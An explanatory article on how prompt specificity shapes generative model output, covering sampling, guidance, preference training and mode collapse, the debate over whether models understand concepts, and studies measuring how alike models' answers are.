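# Prompt sensitivity in generative models: what vague and specific requests reveal about a model's grasp of concepts

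## Prompts, missing detail and the dispute about understanding

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images or other media in response to a prompt, which is the text and any other input, such as a reference picture, that a user supplies. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT turn a prompt into text, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn it into a picture. The result depends heavily on how detailed the prompt is. A bare request for a story or a portrait tends to produce something typical, close to what the next user with the same request will get. A more detailed request produces something different, and often better. Yet image generators have also failed at unusual scenes that users described in full, showing all the right objects but joining the wrong ones together. Whether such failures mean that the models lack a grasp of the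 concepts in the prompt has been in dispute since at least 2022.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

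*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) contains a toy example with a vocabulary of three words. After the prompt "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which convert to probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The model therefore picks a word other than "cat" in about one run in three. Before the conversion, the scores are divided by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50.

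Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one piece per word, each as long as the word's probability. The longest piece gets the most hits and still loses many throws. A word with a 45 percent share at every step would win ten throws in a row only about once in 2,900 tries. For a whole answer $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to a prompt $c$, the probabilities multiply:

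$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The prompt appears in every factor, so changing one word of it can shift the probabilities at every later step. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, and Aboulalaâ remarks that high probability in such a body "means typical, not correct".

Many image generators work by diffusion instead. In training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise to remove, removes a little of it and repeats. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The network receives these numbers at every step, so each step moves the image toward pictures that fit the prompt. The same prompt gives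 a different picture if the starting noise is different.

Most diffusion generators also use guidance, a setting that pushes the picture harder toward the prompt, usually at a cost in variety. At each step the network makes one noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon(c)$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$. The generator then exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $s$ greater than one:

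$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Some newer image generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes one that is autoregressive and embedded directly in the language model GPT-4o. An autoregressive model builds a picture in sequence, with each part depending on the parts before it, much as a language model builds a text.

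In all these systems the output $x$ is a random draw from a distribution $p(x \mid c)$, which gives the probability of each possible output given the prompt $c$. A single good or bad picture may not be typical of what the model produces for a prompt, so judging how the model responds requires looking at many draws.

The generator often receives different words from the ones the user typed, because commercial image systems have a language model rewrite the prompt first, as Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) note in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*. They observe that generators have become fairly reliable at depicting what a prompt states, but are much less reliable at depicting what it implies. Given "a cherry tree in winter", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew spring blossoms. Adding bare branches and light snow to the prompt fixed the picture, with no change to the generator. In April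 2026, OpenAI went further with a "thinking mode", in which the system can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before the picture appears (*ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, 2026). A good result from a short prompt may therefore depend heavily on a language model that supplied the missing detail.

### Missing, added and reworded information

Specificity is how narrowly a prompt limits the possible outputs. "A wet grey terrier asleep on a doormat" rules out nearly all the pictures of dogs that "a dog" allows. The generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, since it cannot draw a dog without giving it a colour. Its default output is what it produces for a feature that the prompt does not mention.

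Underspecification is a narrower idea, because it depends on what somebody needs. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define it as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a developer who builds a trip advisor with a language model. In the prompt, the developer sets the task, asks for a friendly, casual tone, rules out handling bookings and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. A traveller then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July and gets a cheerful itinerary from Beijing through Xi'an to Shanghai. A reply would satisfy the prompt with or without a visa reminder, but a traveller who isn't told about the visa may not get into the country.

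Although that prompt is fairly long and detailed, it is still underspecified. "Write me a poem" leaves almost everything open, but a user who would be happy with any poem has left out nothing essential.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers write prompts. Developers start with a short prompt, expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, and add an instruction when they see something go wrong. This misses requirements that apply only in some cases (visas matter only for travel abroad) and requirements that models seldom break but with serious consequences when they do, such as not suggesting dangerous activities. Models meet many unstated requirements, though less reliably than those stated in the prompt.

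An experimenter can remove information from a prompt, add information, or reword the prompt while keeping the information the same. These changes are easy to confuse because each one alters the prompt slightly and produces a different output. Removing information leaves a choice to the model, so the outputs show its defaults. If the outputs become more varied or less useful, that is not necessarily a defect, because the request has become more open.

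Adding detail to a prompt should logically only narrow the set of acceptable outputs, but it can also shift the distribution the model draws from in other ways. In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, for a stained-glass picture of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. The results were splendid. Alexander then added a moose, because Brahe had owned one as a pet. The new pictures looked more modern, and stained glass appeared as an object in the picture instead of being its style. Alexander guessed that this happened because hardly anyone depicts a moose in stained glass, so the unusual subject moved the pictures away from that style.

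In the broad sense, prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes, whether in content or only in wording. Many researchers reserve the term for changes in wording alone, which should not affect the output if only meaning mattered. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies it to changes in output after small edits that preserve the prompt's meaning. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) likewise limits it to wording, order and format, and uses "specification fragility" for problems caused by missing or implicit detail.

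The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many experiments on wording used underspecified prompts. A typical one might contain a film review but no instruction to judge its sentiment and no list of permitted answers. Rewording such a prompt may well change the answer, but the model had no clear task in the first place. When the researchers supplied the task and the permitted answers, the variation between wordings often shrank, though it did not disappear. So missing information probably causes some of the sensitivity to wording reported in the literature.

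### The dispute

Alexander's stained-glass post also started the argument about understanding. It listed many ways DALL-E 2 had muddled the requests, but Alexander did not see these failures as a permanent limit of the technology and guessed that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of them.

A commenter named Vitor disagreed, and Alexander quoted the comment in a second Astral Codex Ten post, *My Bet*. Vitor argued that the failures were fundamental, because DALL-E 2 could not handle meaning that requires an internal model of the world. Vitor wrote that language models had the same flaw and "only produce good results when the human asks for something vague", such as poetry or fanciful stories without much internal logic. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly that solving it would require solving artificial intelligence as a whole.

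Meeting a precise request is better evidence that a system understands a subject than meeting a vague one. Many outputs satisfy a vague request, so a system with a poor grasp of the subject can produce one by luck, but few outputs satisfy a precise request.

Alexander replied mostly by pointing to how earlier failures had turned out. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple prompts that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, and had concluded that the field should consider different approaches. Alexander tried nine of them on an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3, and counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were marked. Failures that critics took as proof of missing intelligence kept disappearing in the next, larger model. Alexander granted that this does not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence and shows only that these failures were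 poor evidence for his claim.

Some of the remaining errors looked like faults in the question. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus's test counts as wrong. But Americans seldom say they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess. When Alexander rephrased the prompt to ask directly what a person's first language was likely to be, the model answered "English".

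Vitor and Alexander turned the disagreement into a bet on image generators, which Alexander won in 2025, but the dispute continued. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the terms of the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality, which is roughly the ability to understand or build wholes in terms of their parts. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that "real understanding" is what people call pattern-matching once the patterns are as deep as the ones humans can match. A correct picture therefore persuades him but not Marcus and Vitor, who think understanding requires something more.

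Technical evidence also bears on the guess about a better language model. Early generators relied on a text encoder called CLIP, which is largely insensitive to word order, and that would partly explain muddled scenes. Developers have since moved to much larger language models as encoders. But Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, found that three recent generators make little use of the extra information these encoders provide. They replaced each word's encoding with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which erased everything except word meaning and word order. The pictures stayed about as good and as faithful to the prompt, even for pairs such as "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box". The image network in these generators must therefore be working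 out which box goes where. This finding cannot be assumed to hold for DALL-E 2, but it suggests that better encoders are only part of the reason for later progress.

Vitor's remark is compatible with the common experience that vague prompts give dull results and detailed prompts give better ones, because the two involve different standards of success. A stock poem about autumn is dull but still an acceptable answer to a vague request. A detailed prompt can improve the style of a picture while giving the generator more relations to get wrong.

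A poor result may be the fault of the request, the model's habits or the model's concepts. When the cherry tree blossomed in winter, the request may have been at fault because the user never mentioned bare branches. The generator may also have drawn blossoms out of habit, because cherry trees in pictures are mostly in bloom. Or the model may lack any connection between winter and the loss of leaves and flowers. The rewritten prompt shows that the generator could draw a bare cherry tree when asked for one, which rules out the simplest kind of incapacity but does not decide between habit and a missing connection. A user can fix a request and a developer can change training or sampling to loosen a habit, but a missing concept might call for a different kind of system, as Vitor believed. Researchers borrow a distinction from linguistics here, between competence, what a system can do under some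 conditions, and performance, what it does when someone asks in a given way.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can explain why training and sampling would favour typical answers, but not how strong the effect is in a given product. To measure that, researchers send the same open prompt many times and compare the outputs. The results show what a model usually produces, which may be less than it can produce. A model that always draws a golden retriever when the prompt names no breed may still draw any breed on request. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt while holding everything else fixed. Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also show whether a model detects that something is missing and asks about it.

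A case report on unusual combinations of concepts, such as the story of the bet, shows that a model failed or succeeded on a few prompts that somebody chose, often because they were hard. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, gives a failure rate and lets researchers compare models. Neither shows whether a model that succeeds has combined familiar concepts in a new way or has seen something very similar in training. To find that out, researchers have to control the training data, or at least count what is in it.

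## Theory: why an open request gets a typical answer

When a prompt leaves a feature open, the generator settles it by a random draw. Suppose the prompt $c$ is "a dog" and the unstated attribute $a$ is the colour of the coat. The probability of a particular picture $x$ is then a sum over the colours:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(x \mid c, a)\, p(a \mid c)$$

Here $p(a \mid c)$ is the share of each colour among pictures that go with the prompt, and $p(x \mid c, a)$ is the distribution of pictures once the colour is fixed. This identity holds for any probability distribution, and the generator never computes the sum. It is useful because it separates what a model draws when nobody names a colour from what it can draw when somebody does.

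Suppose 60 percent of the dogs in the training pictures are brown, 30 percent black and 10 percent white (the numbers are invented). A model that matched its training data would draw the colours in those proportions. A single request would probably produce a brown dog, but about forty in a hundred would produce a black or white one. If the prompt left five such attributes open, each independent of the others and each with a most common value that appears 60 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of pictures ($0.6^5$) would have the most common value for all five. Most pictures would therefore be unusual in at least one way. The proportions in the training data can explain why one picture looks ordinary, but they can't explain why repeated requests produce pictures that look the same.

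Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this precise with the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt match. For the dogs' colours it is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$, or 46 percent. They prove that a model's collision probability differs from that of its target data by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures mismatch and is zero when the distributions are identical. If it is 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. So if a model's outputs match each other far more often than samples from its target data do, something has moved the model away from the data.

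### Sharpening, and what naming an option does

The simplest such change is to raise every probability to a power $\gamma$ greater than one and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This sharpens the distribution by moving probability from less likely options to more likely ones. With $\gamma = 2$, the dogs' shares become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling. Dividing by their total of 0.46 gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent.

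| Exponent | Brown | Black | White | Two outputs match in colour | Five favourites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% | 29% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 89% | 74% |

Sharpening never changes which colour is the favourite, but a moderate exponent is enough to make the fully typical picture, with all five favourites at once, the usual result instead of a rare one. This is a simple form of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even though many would be acceptable.

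If the user asks for "a black dog", only the black term of the sum remains and $p(a \mid c)$ drops out. A model sharpened to exponent 4 draws a black dog about 6 percent of the time by default, but should draw one nearly every time on request. The prompt rules out brown, so it doesn't matter how much less likely black was. The same goes for white, which an open prompt would produce only about once in 1,400 tries. Sharpening still affects the features that the prompt leaves open, so the user will probably get a typical black dog.

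Forbidding the most common answer works much less well, because the user gets a new default instead of variety. Excluding brown leaves black and white with shares of 30 to 10, which an exponent of 4 turns into 81 to 1. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar pattern when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and 37 in 52 percent when told not to pick 42. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that banning a model's overused character names led it to overuse others.

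### Temperature and guidance

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution in this way, one token at a time. Dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ is the same as raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 2.

This does not raise the probability of each whole answer to the same power, although people often assume it does. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a counterexample with two-letter answers. Let "ab" have a relative weight of 40, "ba" and "bb" 25 each, and "aa" none. Squaring the weights of whole answers gives 1,600 for those that start with "a" and 625 + 625 = 1,250 for those that start with "b", so "a" is the likelier first letter. Temperature acts on the first letter before the second is chosen, so it squares the totals for "a" and "b", 40 and 50, and makes "b" likelier. Sharpening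 whole answers therefore favours an option whose probability is concentrated in a few answers over one whose probability is spread across many. The shares in the table hold for whole answers only if the answers within each option are equally varied, for instance if black dogs appear in as many poses as brown ones.

Temperature is probably not the main cause of generic text, though. Jang and colleagues got their 42s at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

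In image generators, guidance has a related effect. With $w = s - 1$, the guidance formula given earlier becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(c) + w\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

A noise prediction amounts to a direction in which the (noisy) picture becomes more probable, or more exactly the gradient of a log probability with its sign and scale changed. Adding such gradients corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the guided predictions point toward a tilted density:

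$$p_w(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w} \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)^{w}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. The factor $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that a picture matches the prompt, so guidance favours pictures that clearly show the thing requested, which are not always the most common ones. If brown, black and white dogs are equally recognisable as dogs, guidance leaves their shares at 60, 30 and 10 percent. But suppose the white dogs look a little like lambs, and the model gives them half the probability of matching "a dog" that it gives the others. With $w = 3$, their weight falls by a factor of eight, and their share drops from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent.

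The generator only roughly follows this density. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that the guided prediction matches the tilted density at each noise level separately. But a generator carries one picture through all the levels, and the tilted densities at successive levels don't form a single process that it could follow. In a one-dimensional example where they could calculate everything, the sampler still produced a group of outputs that the tilt would have removed.

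Metzer and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable. They measure alignment by how strongly the model's own predictions tie a picture to the prompt, and loss by how far the outputs move from the model's unguided distribution for that prompt. Even with the ideal tilt, at strength $w$ each further unit of alignment moves the outputs another $w$ units away from that distribution, so the loss per unit grows as guidance gets stronger. The proof assumes perfect noise predictions, which trained networks only approximate. In their experiments, standard guidance did worse than the ideal tilt.

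### Preference training

Chat models go through a further stage of training that can sharpen whole answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward $r(c, x)$ that predicts which answers raters prefer, and then they train the model to earn a high reward. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, discourages it from straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it was before this stage. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty is known exactly:

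$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c, x)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in reward turn into exponential differences in probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$ and contains a proof that such training heavily overrepresents majority preferences. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then under the standard model of such choices the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.6/0.4)$. If the reference model produces both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model should give A about 98 percent of the time.

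GX-Chen and colleagues also note that if two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If raters didn't care about the colour of the dog, training would leave the 60/30/10 split unchanged.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do care, in a way nobody intended. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they use the reference model's own log probability as the measure of typicality:

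$$r(c, x) = r_{\text{true}}(c, x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$$

The weight $\alpha$ says how much typicality counts. Inside the exponential, the second term becomes $\exp[(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. It multiplies the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there, and the result is

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(c, x)}{\beta}\right)$$

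Among answers of equal true quality, this is pure sharpening with exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$. The exponent is 2 if $\alpha = \beta$ and 4 if $\alpha = 3\beta$. The effect should be strongest for open requests, because they have many equally good answers, and weak for requests with one right answer.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two large models that had not been through preference training, and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one and 0.65 with the other, both far from zero. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points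 higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

This is decent evidence that raters prefer typical text, but matching on correctness doesn't rule out other differences in quality. Clear, fluent writing is also more probable under a language model, and raters may be right to find it more helpful.

These estimates are also hard to convert into an exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Plugging in 0.57 with $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of 6.7, which would be drastic. But for answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the same estimate implies an exponent of about 1.06, which would hardly matter. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would be about 1.6. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain,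 although its direction looks fairly secure.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the technique that gives the paper by Zhang and colleagues its title, asks a model for a range of answers instead of one. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than a single joke. If the model has collapsed onto its most likely response to each prompt, a request for one joke should keep producing the same joke, but even the most likely set of five has to contain different ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a set could in principle reproduce the reference model's distribution, but not that a real model's set will.

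They tried this on poems, stories and jokes with several commercial and open models. They scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the outputs differed in meaning. Diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when they asked for one answer at a time. The average score rose from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. Human raters also found the outputs more varied, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

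Most of the gain seems to come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. A request for five jokes without probabilities scored 58.8, and one for five poems scored 18.3. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or slightly worse, and so leaves it out of the main experiments.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks for the characters' names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. Ordinary software then drew one set at random. Across 20 models, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name by an average of 89 percent. The models could therefore supply varied names, even though they kept choosing the same ones when they made the choice themselves.

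### Findings that typicality bias does not explain

Some collapse happens without any preference training. Jang and colleagues asked models to pick one option per call according to stated odds, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and compared 200 picks with the target. The error was the share of picks that would have to change to match the target. According to its developers, the chat version of Mistral-7B was trained on example answers without preference training. Its average error was 0.45, up from 0.20 for the original model. In OLMo-2, an open model with a published version for every stage, the average error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after preference training, and to 0.44 after a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Typicality bias cannot account for the rise to 0.32, which came before preference training, though it may well account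 for part of the rise to 0.41.

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) does not always reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues break the average gap in collision probability into three parts. Two of them, random variation between training runs and the squared average error, can only make outputs more alike. The third depends on how the error lines up with the target, and can make outputs either more or less alike. A model that starts out spread over all possible outputs and sees little data will still be too spread out. In small models trained from random starting weights on an artificial language, they found that outputs were too varied with the smallest training sets and too uniform with most larger ones.

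Their tests on human data also gave mixed results. Before fine-tuning on people's solutions to programming problems, two of four chat models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. On opinion surveys, three of the four gave answers that were too uniform. A little fine-tuning on real survey responses made the fourth too uniform as well, but beyond roughly 3,000 examples the median for every model and survey came within 10 percent of the human level. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning as such makes models repetitive. They don't contradict the formula for preference training, because the training here aimed to match people's answers rather than to please raters.

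One recurring story pattern is harder to explain because it is common in models' stories but rare in the training data examined. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that 88 percent of the stories four models wrote on request contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias" and "lighthouse". One of the models was from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data are public. Just under 4 percent of the stories in the data for its later training stages contained any of the words (3,053 of 78,958). The words were even rarer in the web text from the first stage and in published novels.

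Simple sharpening makes common options more common, so it should have shrunk a 4 percent minority. The exception is a minority concentrated in a few answers, which sharpening whole answers can favour. Suppose the lighthouse pattern were a single story with a 4 percent share, while the other 96 percent were split evenly among 960 different stories. Exponent 2 would raise the lighthouse story's share to just over 60 percent, and exponent 3 to about 98 percent. But Hamilton and Mimno found the 3,053 stories scattered across many topics, including fan fiction, so they don't appear to be concentrated in this way. They suspect instead that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill much of the story data, which would leave harmless stories about lighthouse keepers among the few safe choices. In the formula, that would be a difference in true reward,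 not typicality bias.

They leave this guess for future work to test. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the result as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, which is too strong because nobody has retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether Elias still appears.

### Generic output and understanding

None of these mechanisms depends on how well a model understands what it depicts. The dogs' shares would become more concentrated in the same way whether the system had an expert's knowledge of dogs or just picked one of three stored photographs. Generic output is therefore weak evidence for or against understanding.

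Jang and colleagues show that a model's default answers can understate what it can do. When they asked GPT-4o to pick between A and B at odds of 70 to 30, it picked A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. That took little knowledge, since the odds were in the prompt. Their test with American opinion surveys is stronger evidence. The model answered each question 100 times, each time as a different respondent, and the pooled answers missed the real results by 0.46 on average, on the same error scale as before. When they asked it once to estimate how the public had answered, the error fell to 0.22. The model evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

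The theory also takes for granted the factor $p(x \mid c, a)$, the distribution of outputs once the user has named the attribute, which matters most in the dispute about understanding. Naming an option removes its competitors, but the model must still be able to produce that option together with everything else in the prompt. When Scott Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for Tycho Brahe and a moose in stained glass, no other style should have been competing with the one he named. The pictures still drifted away from stained glass, and sharpening over unstated attributes cannot explain why.

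## Measurements of what models produce by default

A model's answers to an open request can be generic because the model repeats itself, or because other models give much the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both. They took 100 open requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of more than 70 language models answer every request 50 times. They discuss 25 of the models in detail. The models sampled at temperature 1, but only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reached 90 percent. Excluding the less likely tokens probably made the answers a little more alike.

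To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The list works like a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the directions coincide and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues averaged it over all pairs among a model's 50 answers to one request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

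Different models sometimes used identical wording. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Raising the temperature to 2 with min-p, a rule that drops very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent, didn't add much variety. About 61 percent of response pairs from the same model still had a similarity score above 0.8.

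In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional chart and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How similar is too similar?

Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. This baseline is very easy to exceed, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them.

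Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained the original answers of 43 models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 percent exceeded 0.8. When software grouped the answers by their embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32 percent exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same point.

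Some of the effect remains, since same-request pairs in the high-temperature test exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original result. The high similarity therefore persists in newer models, but much of the score reflects the shared request.

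The two clusters hold up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the 750 new metaphors about time and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. (The total exceeds 100 percent because some answers gave several metaphors.) In the original data, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving of any kind in 3.3 percent. There is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. A two-dimensional chart can easily suggest otherwise, since the ones Schaeffer and colleagues drew kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings.

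The models look no more inventive after this correction. Of the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, so two such answers drawn at random would both be about rivers roughly 72 percent of the time. If the answers were split evenly between two metaphors, two drawn at random would match in half of cases. But the topic of time turned out to be a favourable example for the original argument, because it showed the least variety within a model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed before collecting data.

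The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues took the failure of min-p as a sign that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, and they tried changing the prompt instead. They tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five raised the variety of the embeddings on most measures. With the strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

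The default loosened, but only modestly. The effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

### Comparisons with people

People also repeat each other, so a model that constantly compares time to a river might just be reproducing a human habit that goes back to Heraclitus. Testing this requires human answers to the same requests, which neither paper has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

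Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, filled part of this gap with answers that volunteers had written for a public chat dataset. They gave the same 390 open prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 models whose weights anyone can download, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each. Using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, they found these averages:

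| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The gap of 0.200 between the first and last rows compares one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model, which is reasonable if the worry is about a culture becoming uniform. The gap between different models and different people is a fairer measure of how generic models are, and it is less than half as large, at 0.093.

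The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which might have inflated the similarity. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to 500 characters, tried two other embedding models, and counted shared four-character sequences without any embedding. The gap between one model and several people remained in every language. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models, so the smaller gap was measured with only one embedding model. Each prompt also had only about three human answers, which makes the figure for any one prompt noisy but shouldn't bias the average.

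High variety can also be misleading. In their data, some of the smallest models appeared highly varied in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the output, they found incoherent strings of characters. Basque was the only language in which people's answers resembled each other more than different models' answers did. More generally, the gap in variety between a model and people tended to be larger in languages that the model translated well. Some of that pattern may arise because competence in a language reduces a model's variety, and some may arise only because incoherent text varies so much.

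Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors, some with ideas from an AI system and some without. They then had three language models do the same tasks as each participant, using personas built from details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, including the AI-assisted one. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 percent of the unassisted writers' variety.

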